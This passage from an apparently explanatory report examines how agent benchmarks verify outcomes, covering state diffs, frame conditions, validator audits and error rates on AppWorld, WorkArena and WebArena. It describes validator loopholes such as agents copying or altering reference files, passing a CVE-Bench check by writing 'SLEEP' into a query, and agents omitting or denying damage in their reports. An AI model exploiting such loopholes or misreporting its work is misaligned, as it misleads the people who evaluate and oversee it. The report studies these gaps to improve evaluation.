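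The score also depends on how the designer divides the goal into assertions. An agent that changed only the assignee would earn half the points if the assignee and the priority had separate assertions, and none with the single assertion above, but it wouldn't pass in either case.

### What a reliable comparison requires

The diff records changes to the environment during the run, whoever made them. If two agents shared one help desk, the validator could count one agent's edits as the other's. Pysklo and colleagues therefore give every run its own section of the database, filled from a template, so many runs can take place at once. Reintjes and colleagues start a new virtual machine for each run and discard all changes after the check.

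Isolation is harder on a service somebody else hosts. Drouin and colleagues provide a setup function that creates the records a task needs and a teardown function that cleans up afterwards. Cleanup works well for records the designer expects the agent to create, but an unexpected edit elsewhere could survive and change the starting state of a later run. Bechard and colleagues avoid depending on a shared server by running each platform in a container, a self-contained package of software that researchers can start on their own machines.

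The validator's reference files also need protection from the agent. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a virtual machine that keeps these files in a separate folder the agent can't see and lets the agent write only to an output folder. Without these restrictions, an agent could copy the expected result or alter the reference file used to check its work.

Starting a task from the same state each time involves fixing the date and the software versions as well as restoring the data. "Book a meeting for tomorrow" has a different correct answer each day, so Rawles and colleagues set the phone's clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 at the start of every task. They also fix the versions of Android and of each app, and choose apps that work without logging in and keep their data on the phone. These choices make the checks dependable but exclude many of the apps people use most, such as those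 for banking and social media.

Saving a full snapshot for every OSWorld task would take gigabytes of storage, mostly for hardware details irrelevant to the task. So Xie and colleagues restore a common snapshot, then run a script that downloads the task's files and opens the right windows. Writing the setup steps took about an hour per task. Building the whole benchmark took nine students more than three months and roughly 1,800 hours of work.

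Some values, such as timestamps and the identifiers that software generates for new records, differ between correct runs even when the start is identical. If the task is to create a ticket, one correct run might give it the identifier 980 and another a long random code. The validator should find the new record by its contents and ignore its identifier. Pysklo and colleagues let designers list the fields to ignore for each task. Designers need to choose these fields carefully, because the same kind of field can be irrelevant in one task and essential in another. The time of the last edit doesn't matter when checking whether ticket 412 has the right assignee, but a ticket's due date could be what the user asked to change.

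When researchers can't reset or inspect the real service, they may have to build a replica. Pysklo and colleagues treat an API as a function f that takes a request r and a state S, and returns a new state and an output. Their replica f̂ should satisfy

f(r, S) = f̂(r, S) for every state S and every request r in R*

where R* is the set of requests that the benchmark's tasks use. Restricting the equation to R* makes the job manageable, since the replicas cover 108 types of request instead of everything the four services offer. However, an agent might find a valid route that the designers didn't foresee. If this route needs a request outside R*, the agent could fail on the replica even though it would have succeeded on the real service. A state-based check accepts any route to the goal, but only among the routes that the environment supports.

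The tests of the replicas also check less than the equation requires. Pysklo and colleagues sent identical requests to the real services and to the replicas, then compared the structure of the responses: the names and types of the fields, how results were divided into pages, and the status codes. They also had a language model probe the real services with unusual requests to find undocumented errors that the replicas should reproduce. Comparing structure would catch a replica that left out the priority field, but not one that returned "Medium" where the real service returned "High".

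Such a fault could make the validator wrong about what an agent would achieve on the real service, even if it read the replica's database perfectly. A stronger test would apply the same changes to both systems and compare the stored values. That requires test accounts on the real services and a way to reset them, and the lack of an easy reset is one of the main reasons for building a replica.

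## Checking that nothing else changed

Suppose another agent assigns ticket 412 to Priya and sets the priority to High, but also moves its due date from Friday to Monday. The assertion in the worked example still passes this run, because exactly one modified record has the right assignee and priority. The customer may wait three extra days because of a change nobody asked for.

Abrich divides a correct outcome into two parts, using terms from software specification. The postcondition is that the requested change was made, with the requested values. The frame condition is that everything else stays as it was. The run with the altered due date meets the postcondition but breaks the frame condition.

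People rarely state the frame condition (what should stay unchanged) when they give an instruction. A manager who wants ticket 412 reassigned doesn't add "and leave the due date alone", so the validator's author has to supply that condition. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked whether 34 simulated tools in four benchmarks behave as described. The description of one tool, which adds data to a mobile phone plan, likewise didn't mention what should stay unchanged, so they wrote both of the tool's frame clauses themselves.

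### The frame problem

The term "frame" comes from a problem that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted a computer to deduce what would be true after a series of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with two rules: painting an object gives it the colour of the paint, and moving an object puts it in the new place.

If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, these rules prove that it is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. The obvious remedy is to add a "frame axiom" for each property that each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, that takes almost M × N axioms. Help desk software with 40 kinds of action and 200 stored fields would need nearly 8,000.

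Logicians eventually found ways to state a general default instead, known as the common sense law of inertia, by which an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. A validator can't rely on this default, because it has to find unexpected changes. But its job is easier, because it can compare the data from before and after the run rather than predict what will change, and a single rule can cover every field.

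Choosing what to compare remains difficult. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by inventing the "fridgeon", which is any particle at a time when his fridge is on, so flipping one switch changes every particle in the universe. Whether an action leaves most things unchanged therefore depends on which properties we count.

This also happens in ordinary databases. If the help desk stores the number of open tickets each employee holds, assigning ticket 412 to Priya might raise her total from six to seven. The instruction doesn't mention the total, but a correct run has to change it. A validator that treated the new total as a side effect would fail every correct run.

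### The closed-world rule

Agent-Diff, the benchmark built on copies of four office services, enforces the frame condition with what Pysklo and colleagues call a closed-world invariant. The assertions must account for every change in the state diff, except changes only to fields that the designer has told the validator to ignore. Any other addition, deletion or modification counts as a side effect, and the agent fails the task. The name comes from the closed-world assumption in logic, which treats anything not known to be true as false.

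For the run that moved the due date, the rule works like this:

| Change to ticket 412 | What accounts for it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignee: none → 27 | The assertion | Allowed |
| Priority: Medium → High | The assertion | Allowed |
| Last edited: 09:00 → 10:14 | The list of ignored fields | Allowed |
| Due date: Friday → Monday | Nothing | The run fails |

This result depends on comparing field by field. Pysklo and colleagues don't make clear whether an assertion accounts only for the fields it names or for the whole record it matches. If it accounts for the whole record, the assertion about ticket 412 would also allow the new due date, and the rule would detect only edits to other records, such as ticket 413. A designer who wants to protect the rest of a record needs assertions to account only for the fields they name.

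The rule also affects partial scores. Let "clean" equal 1 if the diff contains no side effects and 0 otherwise. Then

pass = clean × [1 if every assertion holds, otherwise 0]

score = clean × (number of assertions that hold)

An agent that satisfies nine of ten assertions and changes one stray field therefore scores zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. This is deliberate, but neither the pass rate nor the score shows whether a low result came from incomplete work or careless extra work.

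A closed-world check also covers only what the database stores. Pysklo and colleagues didn't require their replicas to reproduce internal effects such as notifications, analytics and caching, because the agent can't see them. But other people may see them, and an agent could bother someone with five identical notifications. A diff can't show this if the replica doesn't store notifications.

### Testing validators with edited runs

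Validators can have faults for years without anyone noticing. As *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out, every test run uses the validator but none of them tests it. Mutation testing is a standard way for software engineers to check their tests. They plant a fault in a program and see whether the tests detect it. Abrich adapted this method to AppWorld and WorkArena, using the benchmark's correct run in place of the program and the validator in place of its tests.

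Each experiment began with a reference solution that the validator accepts. Abrich made one edit to it by hand, then ran the edited version from a fresh start using the benchmark's normal actions. A separate end-state check inspected the stored data before the validator graded the run.

Some edits broke the postcondition by leaving a claim of success with no writes, dropping the last write, or changing one of the requested values. Other edits broke the frame condition by repeating the last write in AppWorld or filling an extra form field in WorkArena. In a third test, Abrich gave one task's validator the correct run of a nearly identical task, such as one with a different amount or recipient.

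The end-state check was necessary because an edit can be harmless. For example, liking a song twice may leave the same data as liking it once. Abrich therefore counted a pass as a false positive only if the check confirmed the wrong effect. For AppWorld, the check compared the number of writes to each database table with the number in the correct run. For WorkArena's extra fields, it read the saved record through ServiceNow's API and compared the values.

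| Planted error | Benchmark | Runs graded | Failed | Passed, but not shown to be wrong | Confirmed false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| Unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

No omission or wrong value produced a confirmed false positive. The nine WorkArena passes in the second row were harmless because the omitted field defaulted to the requested value. Both validators rejected all 75 runs that claimed success but wrote nothing, although a keyword search of the agent's closing message would have passed those runs. They also rejected all 118 runs that had correctly completed a nearly identical task.

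All 42 confirmed false positives were unrequested changes. The two benchmarks missed these changes for different reasons.

### Duplicate writes in AppWorld

In one AppWorld template, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich's edited run sent the last one twice, and AppWorld's tests passed it even though one coworker received two requests for the same money and an extra notification.

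The tests cover part of the frame condition. They check which tables changed and that the agent didn't edit or delete any existing request. These checks miss the duplicate request because it is a new row in a table that is supposed to change. The tests also match the new requests to the expected shares by recipient, so two requests to the same coworker become one entry, and no test counts the rows. In the other affected template, which adds songs to a queue, the tests compare sets of songs. This also misses duplicates, because a set holds only one copy of each item.

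AppWorld generates three tasks from each template, and the duplicate passed in all six tasks from these two templates. Abrich audited 16 templates. In 11 of them, repeating the last write added no counted write, which explains the 33 unconfirmed passes. In the other five, the repeat added data, and the tests caught it in three but missed it in these two.

The repair added one assertion to each template. The dinner tests now required exactly one new request for each coworker who still owed money, and the queue tests required the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired tests failed all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends this kind of count.

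Counting closes this gap but doesn't enforce the whole frame condition. Abrich also tried the repaired tests on 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the original tests, and all 13 passed again. In one of those runs, the agent had also started playing music, which nobody requested, and both versions of the tests accepted that change.

Agents repeat such calls even without an auditor prompting them, for instance when a request times out and they can't tell whether it went through. Of 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 89 passed and 29 repeated the call with the same content. All 29 failed, nine of them on a test that required exactly one new request. So the loophole gave no undeserved passes in that sample, though the sample doesn't include the affected tasks. One of the two templates is also in a training set, where the duplicate would earn full reward.

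### Extra fields in WorkArena

WorkArena checks for unrequested changes in tasks that involve filling in a form. A script in the web page monitors the fields that the task doesn't mention. If one of them changes, the script sets a flag, and the validator fails any run in which it finds the flag.

The flag exists only in the page, and submitting the form loads a new page. When Abrich called the validator once after submission, it found no flag and passed all 36 runs with an extra field filled. The validator read the requested values from the database, where they remained after submission, but it relied on the browser for evidence of other changes, and that evidence was usually gone before the validator ran.

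WorkArena normally runs on a framework called BrowserGym, which calls the validator after every step the agent takes. Abrich therefore repeated the experiment with a check after each field entry. The outcome now depended on the type of field and the order of filling:

| Extra field | When the run filled it | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | First | 12 | All failed |
| Drop-down menu | Last | 4 | All failed |
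| Text, or a link to another record | Last | 8 | All passed |

Abrich attributes this to timing. The browser reports a change to a drop-down menu as soon as the user picks an option, but it reports a change to a text field only when the user leaves the field. If the text field comes last, the user leaves it by clicking Submit, so the script sets the flag just before the new page erases it. If an agent fills the field and submits the form within one step, the only check comes after submission, as in the first experiment.

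Abrich then made a copy of the validator that also saved the flag in browser storage outside the page. This copy rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones. Another possible fix, which Abrich didn't test, is to ignore the page and compare the saved record's other fields with their default values.

### What the audit can and cannot establish

The audit proves that these loopholes exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. Abrich wrote every edit after reading the validators' code, so the finding that they missed 42 extra changes but no omissions partly reflects where Abrich looked. The templates also weren't a random sample. In AppWorld, the only unrequested change Abrich tested was a repeat of the last call, so the audit didn't cover edits to unrelated records.

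The counts also make the evidence look larger than it is. The 36 WorkArena runs consist of three runs for each of 12 fields, on two kinds of form. Another 48 planned pairs of edited and correct runs gave no usable result. An earlier version of the audit counted nine more false positives, until Abrich found that the form-filling program had overwritten the serial number the validator expected. Abrich runs a company whose automation software includes tools for checking the effects of automated actions, so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the audit's code and evidence are public.

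Other work also suggests that validators can miss collateral changes. Abrich describes a preprint by S. Sun, who edited the final data of correct runs in three benchmarks and reran the official validators. The validators rejected 100 of 110 harmful edits, and all ten they missed were collateral changes in one benchmark, ToolSandbox. A WorkArena user reported, from reading the code, that its validator for deleting a record would also accept the deletion of unrelated records. This evidence covers only a few benchmarks, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that designers start writing a test from the instruction, which lists what should change.

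### Failed runs that leave damage

The frame condition also matters when the agent fails. If the agent assigns ticket 412 to Priya but stops before setting the priority, a validator correctly returns "fail". It would return the same verdict for an agent that gave up without changing the ticket. The second failure is easier for the company to deal with, because nobody has to find and repair a half-finished change.

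In LegacyWorld, Reintjes and colleagues separate these outcomes. They borrow the idea of atomicity from databases, which here means that a run should either complete the whole task or leave no unintended lasting changes. Their validators check the intended effects and any answer the agent returns, and look for unexpected changes to the files, database rows and application settings they monitor. The researchers then combine the result with the agent's own report. If the agent failed or stopped, the run is a "valid failure" when the data is left in an acceptable condition and an "invalid failure" when unwanted changes remain.

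With expert-written instructions, the six agents produced these results, in percent of 28 tasks:

| Agent | Valid success | Invalid success | Valid failure | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
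| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9 | 28.6 | 21.4 | 7.1 |

GPT-5.4 completed only one of 28 tasks, but its atomicity was perfect because its 27 failures left the monitored data unchanged. Atomicity therefore has to appear next to the success rate. Across all six agents, five of the 71 runs that ended without a report of success left unwanted changes. Invalid successes were more common, but they also include wrong answers to questions, so they aren't a count of side effects. Each agent ran each task only once, so small differences between agents mean little.

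LegacyWorld and Agent-Diff can score half-finished work differently. An agent that changed only the assignee can get partial credit under Agent-Diff's rules, but LegacyWorld would typically classify the same run as an invalid failure, which is worse than doing nothing. Partial credit makes sense for measuring progress, but atomicity (making all the required changes or none) matters more when someone has to clean up afterwards.

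The agent's own account is an unreliable way to detect such damage. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small language models risky tasks on nine database systems. When agents caused damage, they gave no usable account of it at least a fifth of the time, usually because they reached the turn limit before reporting. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, the agents missed or denied the change.

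### The cost of strictness

A rule against all other changes will also fail harmless runs. Suppose an agent searches for ticket 412 by typing "printer" into the search box, opens ticket 413 by mistake, goes back and then completes the task correctly. The help desk may now have a new entry in its search history, a read mark on ticket 413 and several new lines in its activity log. An agent that used a direct link would leave fewer traces. If the validator accepts only the traces of the direct route, it has the same main weakness as matching action logs.

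Designers can add these tables and fields to the ignore list, but the validator will then miss any unwanted changes to them. If it ignored notifications, for example, it would miss the second payment notice in AppWorld. Read marks usually don't matter on a help desk, but in a messaging app they can cause the owner to overlook a message they haven't read. A good list therefore depends on the task, and somebody has to decide which changes matter to the software's users.

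Suppose a strict rule changes the example rates from earlier in the report, cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% but lowering recall from 0.9 to 0.8 because it fails more harmless runs. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, precision rises from 49% to 81%. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, precision was already above 99%, but the share of fail verdicts that are wrong rises from 49% to 65%. A strict rule with a poor ignore list therefore harms the measurement of strong agents most.

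People sometimes disagree about whether a change was requested. Kaya and colleagues told agents to tidy up a database by removing everything except five named tables. A backup copy of the orders table wasn't on the list, so deleting it followed the instruction literally, but under the study's planned measure it was a loss. In the default database setup, a backup copy was the only thing lost in 215 of the 392 trials with losses. On MySQL in that setup, the loss rate was 15% with the copies included and 7% counting only original rows.

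Abrich suggests that one comparison of the whole end state could replace separate assertions for each template, and names varying fields and multiple valid end states as the drawbacks to measure. On a shared server like the one Abrich used for WorkArena, the comparison could also pick up other people's edits. Abrich also raises the possibility of subtracting a penalty for side effects from the agent's reward. A penalty could count a deleted table more heavily than a stray search entry, but the designer would first have to decide how much worse the deleted table is.

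## How often each kind of check has been wrong

Abrich's audit showed that validators can make certain mistakes, but not how often they make them on ordinary runs. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues measured this for web agents in *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of 1,302 runs by agents built on four language models.

The runs come from five benchmarks. Earlier sections covered WebArena and WorkArena. VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images, such as finding a product by its appearance. WorkArena++ has longer ServiceNow tasks made up of several sub-tasks, and AssistantBench consists of questions that agents must answer by searching the live web.

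Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning from each run. They recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. A second person also labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed with the first reviewer about whether the agent succeeded in 89.3% of them.

### Official validators against expert labels

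Lù and colleagues kept 196 runs for development and used the other 1,106 to compare the benchmarks' own validators with the experts. The counts below follow from their published percentages:

| Benchmark | Precision | Recall | Passes that were real | Successes that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 100.0% | 91.9% | 34 of 34 | 34 of 37 |
| VisualWebArena | 85.2% | 58.2% | 46 of 54 | 46 of 79 |
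| WorkArena++ | 83.3% | 38.5% | 20 of 24 | 20 of 52 |
| WebArena | 79.0% | 53.8% | 64 of 81 | 64 of 119 |
| AssistantBench | 25.0% | 12.5% | 1 of 4 | 1 of 8 |
| All five | 83.8% | 55.9% | 165 of 197 | 165 of 295 |

Across the five benchmarks, the validators produced 32 false positives and 130 false negatives. One WebArena question asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the validator failed the run because it accepted only the park's name.

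The false negatives pulled down most of the agents' scores. In this table, the first figure in each cell is the success rate according to the experts, and the second is the rate according to the official validator, both in percent:

| Benchmark | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 68.8 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 56.2 / 56.2 | 56.2 / 56.2 |
| VisualWebArena | 28.3 / 23.9 | 35.9 / 17.4 | not run | 21.7 / 17.4 |
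| WorkArena++ | 18.4 / 8.1 | 18.4 / 4.6 | 9.2 / 3.5 | 13.8 / 11.5 |
| WebArena | 55.1 / 30.8 | 42.3 / 25.6 | 22.4 / 18.4 | 33.3 / 29.5 |
| AssistantBench | 11.1 / 0.8 | 14.8 / 3.7 | 3.7 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 2.2 |
| All five | 33.0 / 20.4 | 31.3 / 16.3 | 17.0 / 13.3 | 22.3 / 19.5 |

WorkArena's validator missed three successes, all of them Claude's. On AssistantBench, the validator sometimes gives a higher success rate than the experts do, probably because it gives partial credit. It scores an answer by how many words it shares with the reference (Xue, Qi and colleagues, *An Illusion of Progress?*, 2025).

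The validator's success rate can be close to the experts' even when it misjudges individual runs, because false positives and false negatives cancel out. On WebArena as a whole, the experts counted 119 successes in 310 runs. The validator passed 81 runs, 17 of which were failures.

Lù and colleagues also tested 12 LLM judges on these runs, and the judges tended to make the opposite mistake, passing runs that had failed. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o and read a text description of the final page, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. In one VisualWebArena task, the agent was asked to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart. A judge wrongly classified the purchase as complete and passed the run. Checking the shop's orders would have shown that the agent hadn't bought the cereal.

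The judges were much worse at detecting side effects. The experts flagged possible side effects in 72 of the 1,106 runs. The GPT-4o judge flagged 66 of those, but it flagged roughly 860 runs in total.

### An audit of recorded failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues examined only runs that the benchmarks had marked as failures, 93 from AgentRewardBench and 57 from published runs on OSWorld-Verified, a later release of OSWorld. They shuffled each benchmark's runs and drew from each agent in turn so that no single agent dominated the sample.

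Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, separately sorted all 150 runs into real failures, false negatives, broken tasks and unclear cases, and gave a reason for each real failure. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the reason, plus 30 on which they agreed. Neither group saw the models' labels or the other group's. The human labels were final for those 104 runs, with a majority vote where the groups differed. The other 46 labels come from the two models alone.

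By these labels, 23 of the 150 fail verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. Sixteen were false negatives and seven came from broken tasks. Five of the broken tasks were in AssistantBench, where search engines had stopped working or websites blocked automated visitors.

The table below gives the false negatives by benchmark. The 95% intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The last column gives the same measure from AgentRewardBench, calculated from the counts above.

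| Benchmark | False negatives among audited fails | 95% interval | False negatives among all fails, by AgentRewardBench's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 5 of 23 (22%) | 10% to 42% | 55 of 229 (24%) |
| OSWorld | 8 of 57 (14%) | 7% to 25% | not included |
| VisualWebArena | 3 of 23 (13%) | 5% to 32% | 33 of 222 (15%) |
| WorkArena | 0 of 24 (0%) | 0% to 14% | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| AssistantBench | 0 of 23 (0%) | 0% to 14% | 7 of 104 (7%) |
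| WorkArena++ | not included | – | 32 of 324 (10%) |

The two studies reached similar totals for WebArena and VisualWebArena. The audit reused AgentRewardBench's runs, so the samples aren't independent, but different reviewers labelled the runs.

The intervals for WebArena and WorkArena overlap between about 10% and 14%, so both results are compatible with a shared error rate in that range, but overlap is a weak test of whether two rates differ. If the two benchmarks had the same rate, there would be only about a 2% chance that all five false negatives would fall among WebArena's 23 runs and none among WorkArena's 24. That figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence for a difference, because these two benchmarks are the extremes of a larger set.

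The audit measured the share of fail verdicts that were wrong, which is different from recall. On WorkArena++, for example, the validator missed 62% of the successes in AgentRewardBench, but only 10% of its fail verdicts were wrong, because the agents failed most of the tasks. Low success rates probably also explain why the audit found no false negatives on AssistantBench, even though its validator matches text. The audit included no pass verdicts, so it can't be used to estimate precision.

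### A human review of WebArena-Lite

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed every failure by a GPT-5.5 agent on 165 WebArena tasks. They ran the agent in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without written guidance on how to do the task. The agent kept a running memory of its progress in all four.

The reviewers changed a fail to a success only if the records showed that the agent had met every requirement. They relied first on the environment's state, then on screenshots, the results of each action and the final answer. They could use the agent's own memory to find evidence, but not to override it. This was sensible, since in one setting the memory recorded 100% completion in seven of the 102 runs that remained failures after the review.

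| Setting | Passed by the validator | Successes after review | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 | 58 | 9 (5.5 points) |
| 15 actions with guidance | 49 | 61 | 12 (7.3 points) |
| 25 actions | 43 | 57 | 14 (8.5 points) |
| 25 actions with guidance | 51 | 63 | 12 (7.3 points) |

The validator missed 47 successes. Some were correct answers in the wrong format, and others were changes to the website that the final check didn't detect. Sometimes the agent reached the right result but ended the run in a way the validator couldn't accept. Gan and colleagues don't say how many of the 47 had each cause, so the total can't be attributed to string matching alone.

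Across the four settings, the validator passed 192 runs and missed 47 successes, so its recall was 80%, or lower if some of the passes, which nobody reviewed, were false positives. This upper limit is much higher than the 54% that AgentRewardBench found for WebArena. The agents and task selection were different, and the reviewers may have overturned fewer verdicts because they demanded proof. The four settings also share 165 tasks, so one faulty check could account for up to four of the 47 missed successes.

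### Undeserved passes on WebArena

Validator errors can also raise scores. In the introduction to their checklist, Zhu and colleagues say that problems with string matching inflated WebArena scores by 5.2%. But that figure is the top of the range given earlier, which also covers errors by the LLM judge, so string matching caused only part of the inflation.

In one judge's error, a user asked how long it would take to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes, but the judge accepted the agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53.

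AgentRewardBench's labels suggest an effect of similar size. The 17 false positives raised WebArena's success rate by 5.5 percentage points. But the 55 false negatives lowered it by 17.7 points, so the score was 26.1%, compared with 38.4% by the experts' labels. Оnly measuring inflation, or only reviewing failures, therefore gives a misleading picture of WebArena's accuracy.

### Disputes over the human labels

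All of these error rates are accurate only if the reviewers were right. In a Microsoft project to build an LLM-based validator, an expert rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled as successes and judged eight to be failures (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*). In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot.

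Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 27%, but by the definitions used earlier it is one minus precision. The sample has only 30 runs, so the 95% interval is about 14% to 44%, and a single person made the new labels. Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of success. Under Microsoft's guidelines, a run with an unrequested side effect normally fails, while AgentRewardBench records side effects separately from success.

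Even so, an error rate of this size would matter a great deal. If 27% of the 295 successes in AgentRewardBench's test runs were really failures, that would be about 79 runs. The effect depends on what the official validators had decided about them:

| Verdict on the 79 disputed runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, for comparison | 84% | 56% |
| Validators failed all 79 | 84% | 76% |
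| Validators passed all 79 | 44% | 40% |

The first possibility would mean that many of the apparent false negatives were the experts' mistakes, and the second that the validators and the experts had often missed the same errors. The 30 rechecked runs don't show which is closer to the truth, because Rosset and colleagues don't report the official verdicts on them.

People seem to give agents too much credit at first. Rosset and colleagues had at least two people label each of 106 runs on live websites, and pairs of annotators agreed on success about 80% of the time. The annotators then read the LLM-based validator's reasoning and could change their minds. They changed 34 judgments, about one in six, and 31 of those went from success to failure. One annotator had passed an agent that was looking for the cheapest used Porsche 911 meeting several conditions. The agent had set the right filters,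 but a cheaper car than the one it chose was visible in the results. Some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, but an oversight like this one is easy to confirm from the screenshots.

The audit's labels were also uncertain. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, the two human groups agreed on 85.6% of verdicts. The share of fail verdicts that each reviewer considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one human group. The 104 runs included every case on which the models disagreed, so they were harder than average.

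When Dong and colleagues removed screenshots from the evidence given to reviewers, GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives, down from 14, and Claude found 6, down from 10. An audit based only on text logs could therefore miss many of a validator's mistakes.

### Are state-based checks more precise?

WorkArena's validators rely mostly on stored records, and all 34 of their passes were correct. WebArena's rely more on text, and about a fifth of their passes were wrong. The kind of check may not explain the whole difference, because precision also depends on how often agents succeed. According to the experts, agents succeeded in 58% of the WorkArena runs and 38% of the WebArena runs.

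The false positive rate allows for this difference because it counts only failed runs. The last column of this table gives the precision that each validator would have if half of all runs succeeded and its error rates stayed the same:

| Benchmark | Success rate, by experts | False positives among failed runs | Measured precision | Precision at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 58% | 0 of 27 (0%) | 100% | 100% |
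| WorkArena++ | 15% | 4 of 296 (1.4%) | 83% | 97% |
| AssistantBench | 7% | 3 of 100 (3.0%) | 25% | 81% |
| VisualWebArena | 29% | 8 of 197 (4.1%) | 85% | 93% |
| WebArena | 38% | 17 of 191 (8.9%) | 79% | 86% |

The two ServiceNow benchmarks have the lowest false positive rates. Together, their validators passed 4 of 323 failed runs (1.2%), while the other three benchmarks' validators passed 28 of 488 (5.7%). WorkArena++ had slightly lower precision than VisualWebArena only because agents rarely completed its tasks. The false positive rates therefore support the claim about state-based checks better than the raw precision figures do.

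It still doesn't isolate the effect of the checking method. WorkArena's basic tasks often end in a single record with specified values, while many WebArena tasks end in an answer that agents can phrase in different ways. The failures also differ, since an agent that gets lost early in a long WorkArena++ task may leave nothing that any validator would mistake for success. Rosset and colleagues found that 707 of AgentRewardBench's 1,302 runs reached their step limit, and the experts judged 94% of those to be failures. Many of those failures were probably easy to reject.

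WebArena and WorkArena also each use a mix of methods, and the samples are small. WorkArena had no false positives in 27 failed runs, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 12%. Those runs came from four agents attempting the same 16 tasks, so they give less information than runs on 27 separate tasks would.

The expert labels also leave out a type of error that earlier sections found in state-based checks. AgentRewardBench records side effects separately, so a run can count as a success even if the agent changed something it shouldn't have. WorkArena's perfect precision is therefore consistent with Abrich's finding that its validator passed 36 runs with an extra field filled in. Its precision could be lower if the definition of success included the frame condition.

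A state-based check can also have a high false positive rate if it looks for the wrong evidence. Zhu and colleagues examined CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known security flaws in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent has to make a database pause by getting it to run the SLEEP command. The validator searched the database's log for the word "SLEEP" but didn't check whether the command had run, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

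### Low recall on WorkArena++ and OSWorld

WorkArena++ is the clearest example of how state-based checks can have poor recall. Its validators run on the same platform as WorkArena's, but they passed only 20 of 52 successes. The published results narrow down the possible causes but don't establish which is responsible.

A task with several sub-tasks gives a validator more chances to reject a correct run. But if each sub-task's check had WorkArena's recall of 91.9% and errors were independent, a task would need about 11 checks for recall to fall to 38.5%. The number of checks is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop unless the individual checks are also stricter.

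GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL attempted the same WorkArena++ tasks. The experts counted 16 successes for GPT-4o, but the validator passed only four of its runs, so the validator's recall for GPT-4o was at most 25%. Qwen2.5-VL had 12 successes and 10 passes. Even if all four of the benchmark's false positives were among those 10, the recall for Qwen2.5-VL was at least 50%. This suggests that the validator's verdicts depended on how an agent carried out or ended a task, not just on the task.

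Some of these runs may not have tested a state-based check. Of the 100 WorkArena++ tasks in AgentRewardBench, 21 were impossible to complete, so the right response was presumably for the agent to report the problem. The experts may also have overlooked mistakes in long runs, in which case the validator was right to fail some of them.

According to the audit, OSWorld's eight false negatives were valid solutions that the validators didn't allow for. This is a weakness in its state-based checks, but their recall can't be calculated from these errors alone because it also depends on how many runs passed. If every pass was correct and 14% of fail verdicts were wrong, recall would be about 88% for an agent that passed half of its tasks and about 44% for one that passed a tenth.

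A fairer comparison would grade the same runs with both kinds of check and have people review both the passes and the fails. AgentRewardBench's labels could provide a first approximation. Lù and colleagues chose their WebArena tasks from each combination of website and checking method, so researchers could compare answer checks with page checks within a single benchmark. The published tables group the results by benchmark and agent, not by checking method.

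## What validator errors do to scores and training

An agent's score, the share of its runs that the validator passes, adds the successes that pass to the failures that pass:

s = p·r + (1 − p)·f

An agent that always fails scores f, the validator's false positive rate, and one that always succeeds scores r, the validator's recall. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.05, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time scores about 9%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time scores about 82%. The errors raise the scores of weak agents and lower those of strong ones. In this example, they cancel out for an agent that succeeds a third of the time.

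### Correcting a score

Solving the formula for p gives an estimate of the true success rate:

p = (s − f) / (r − f)

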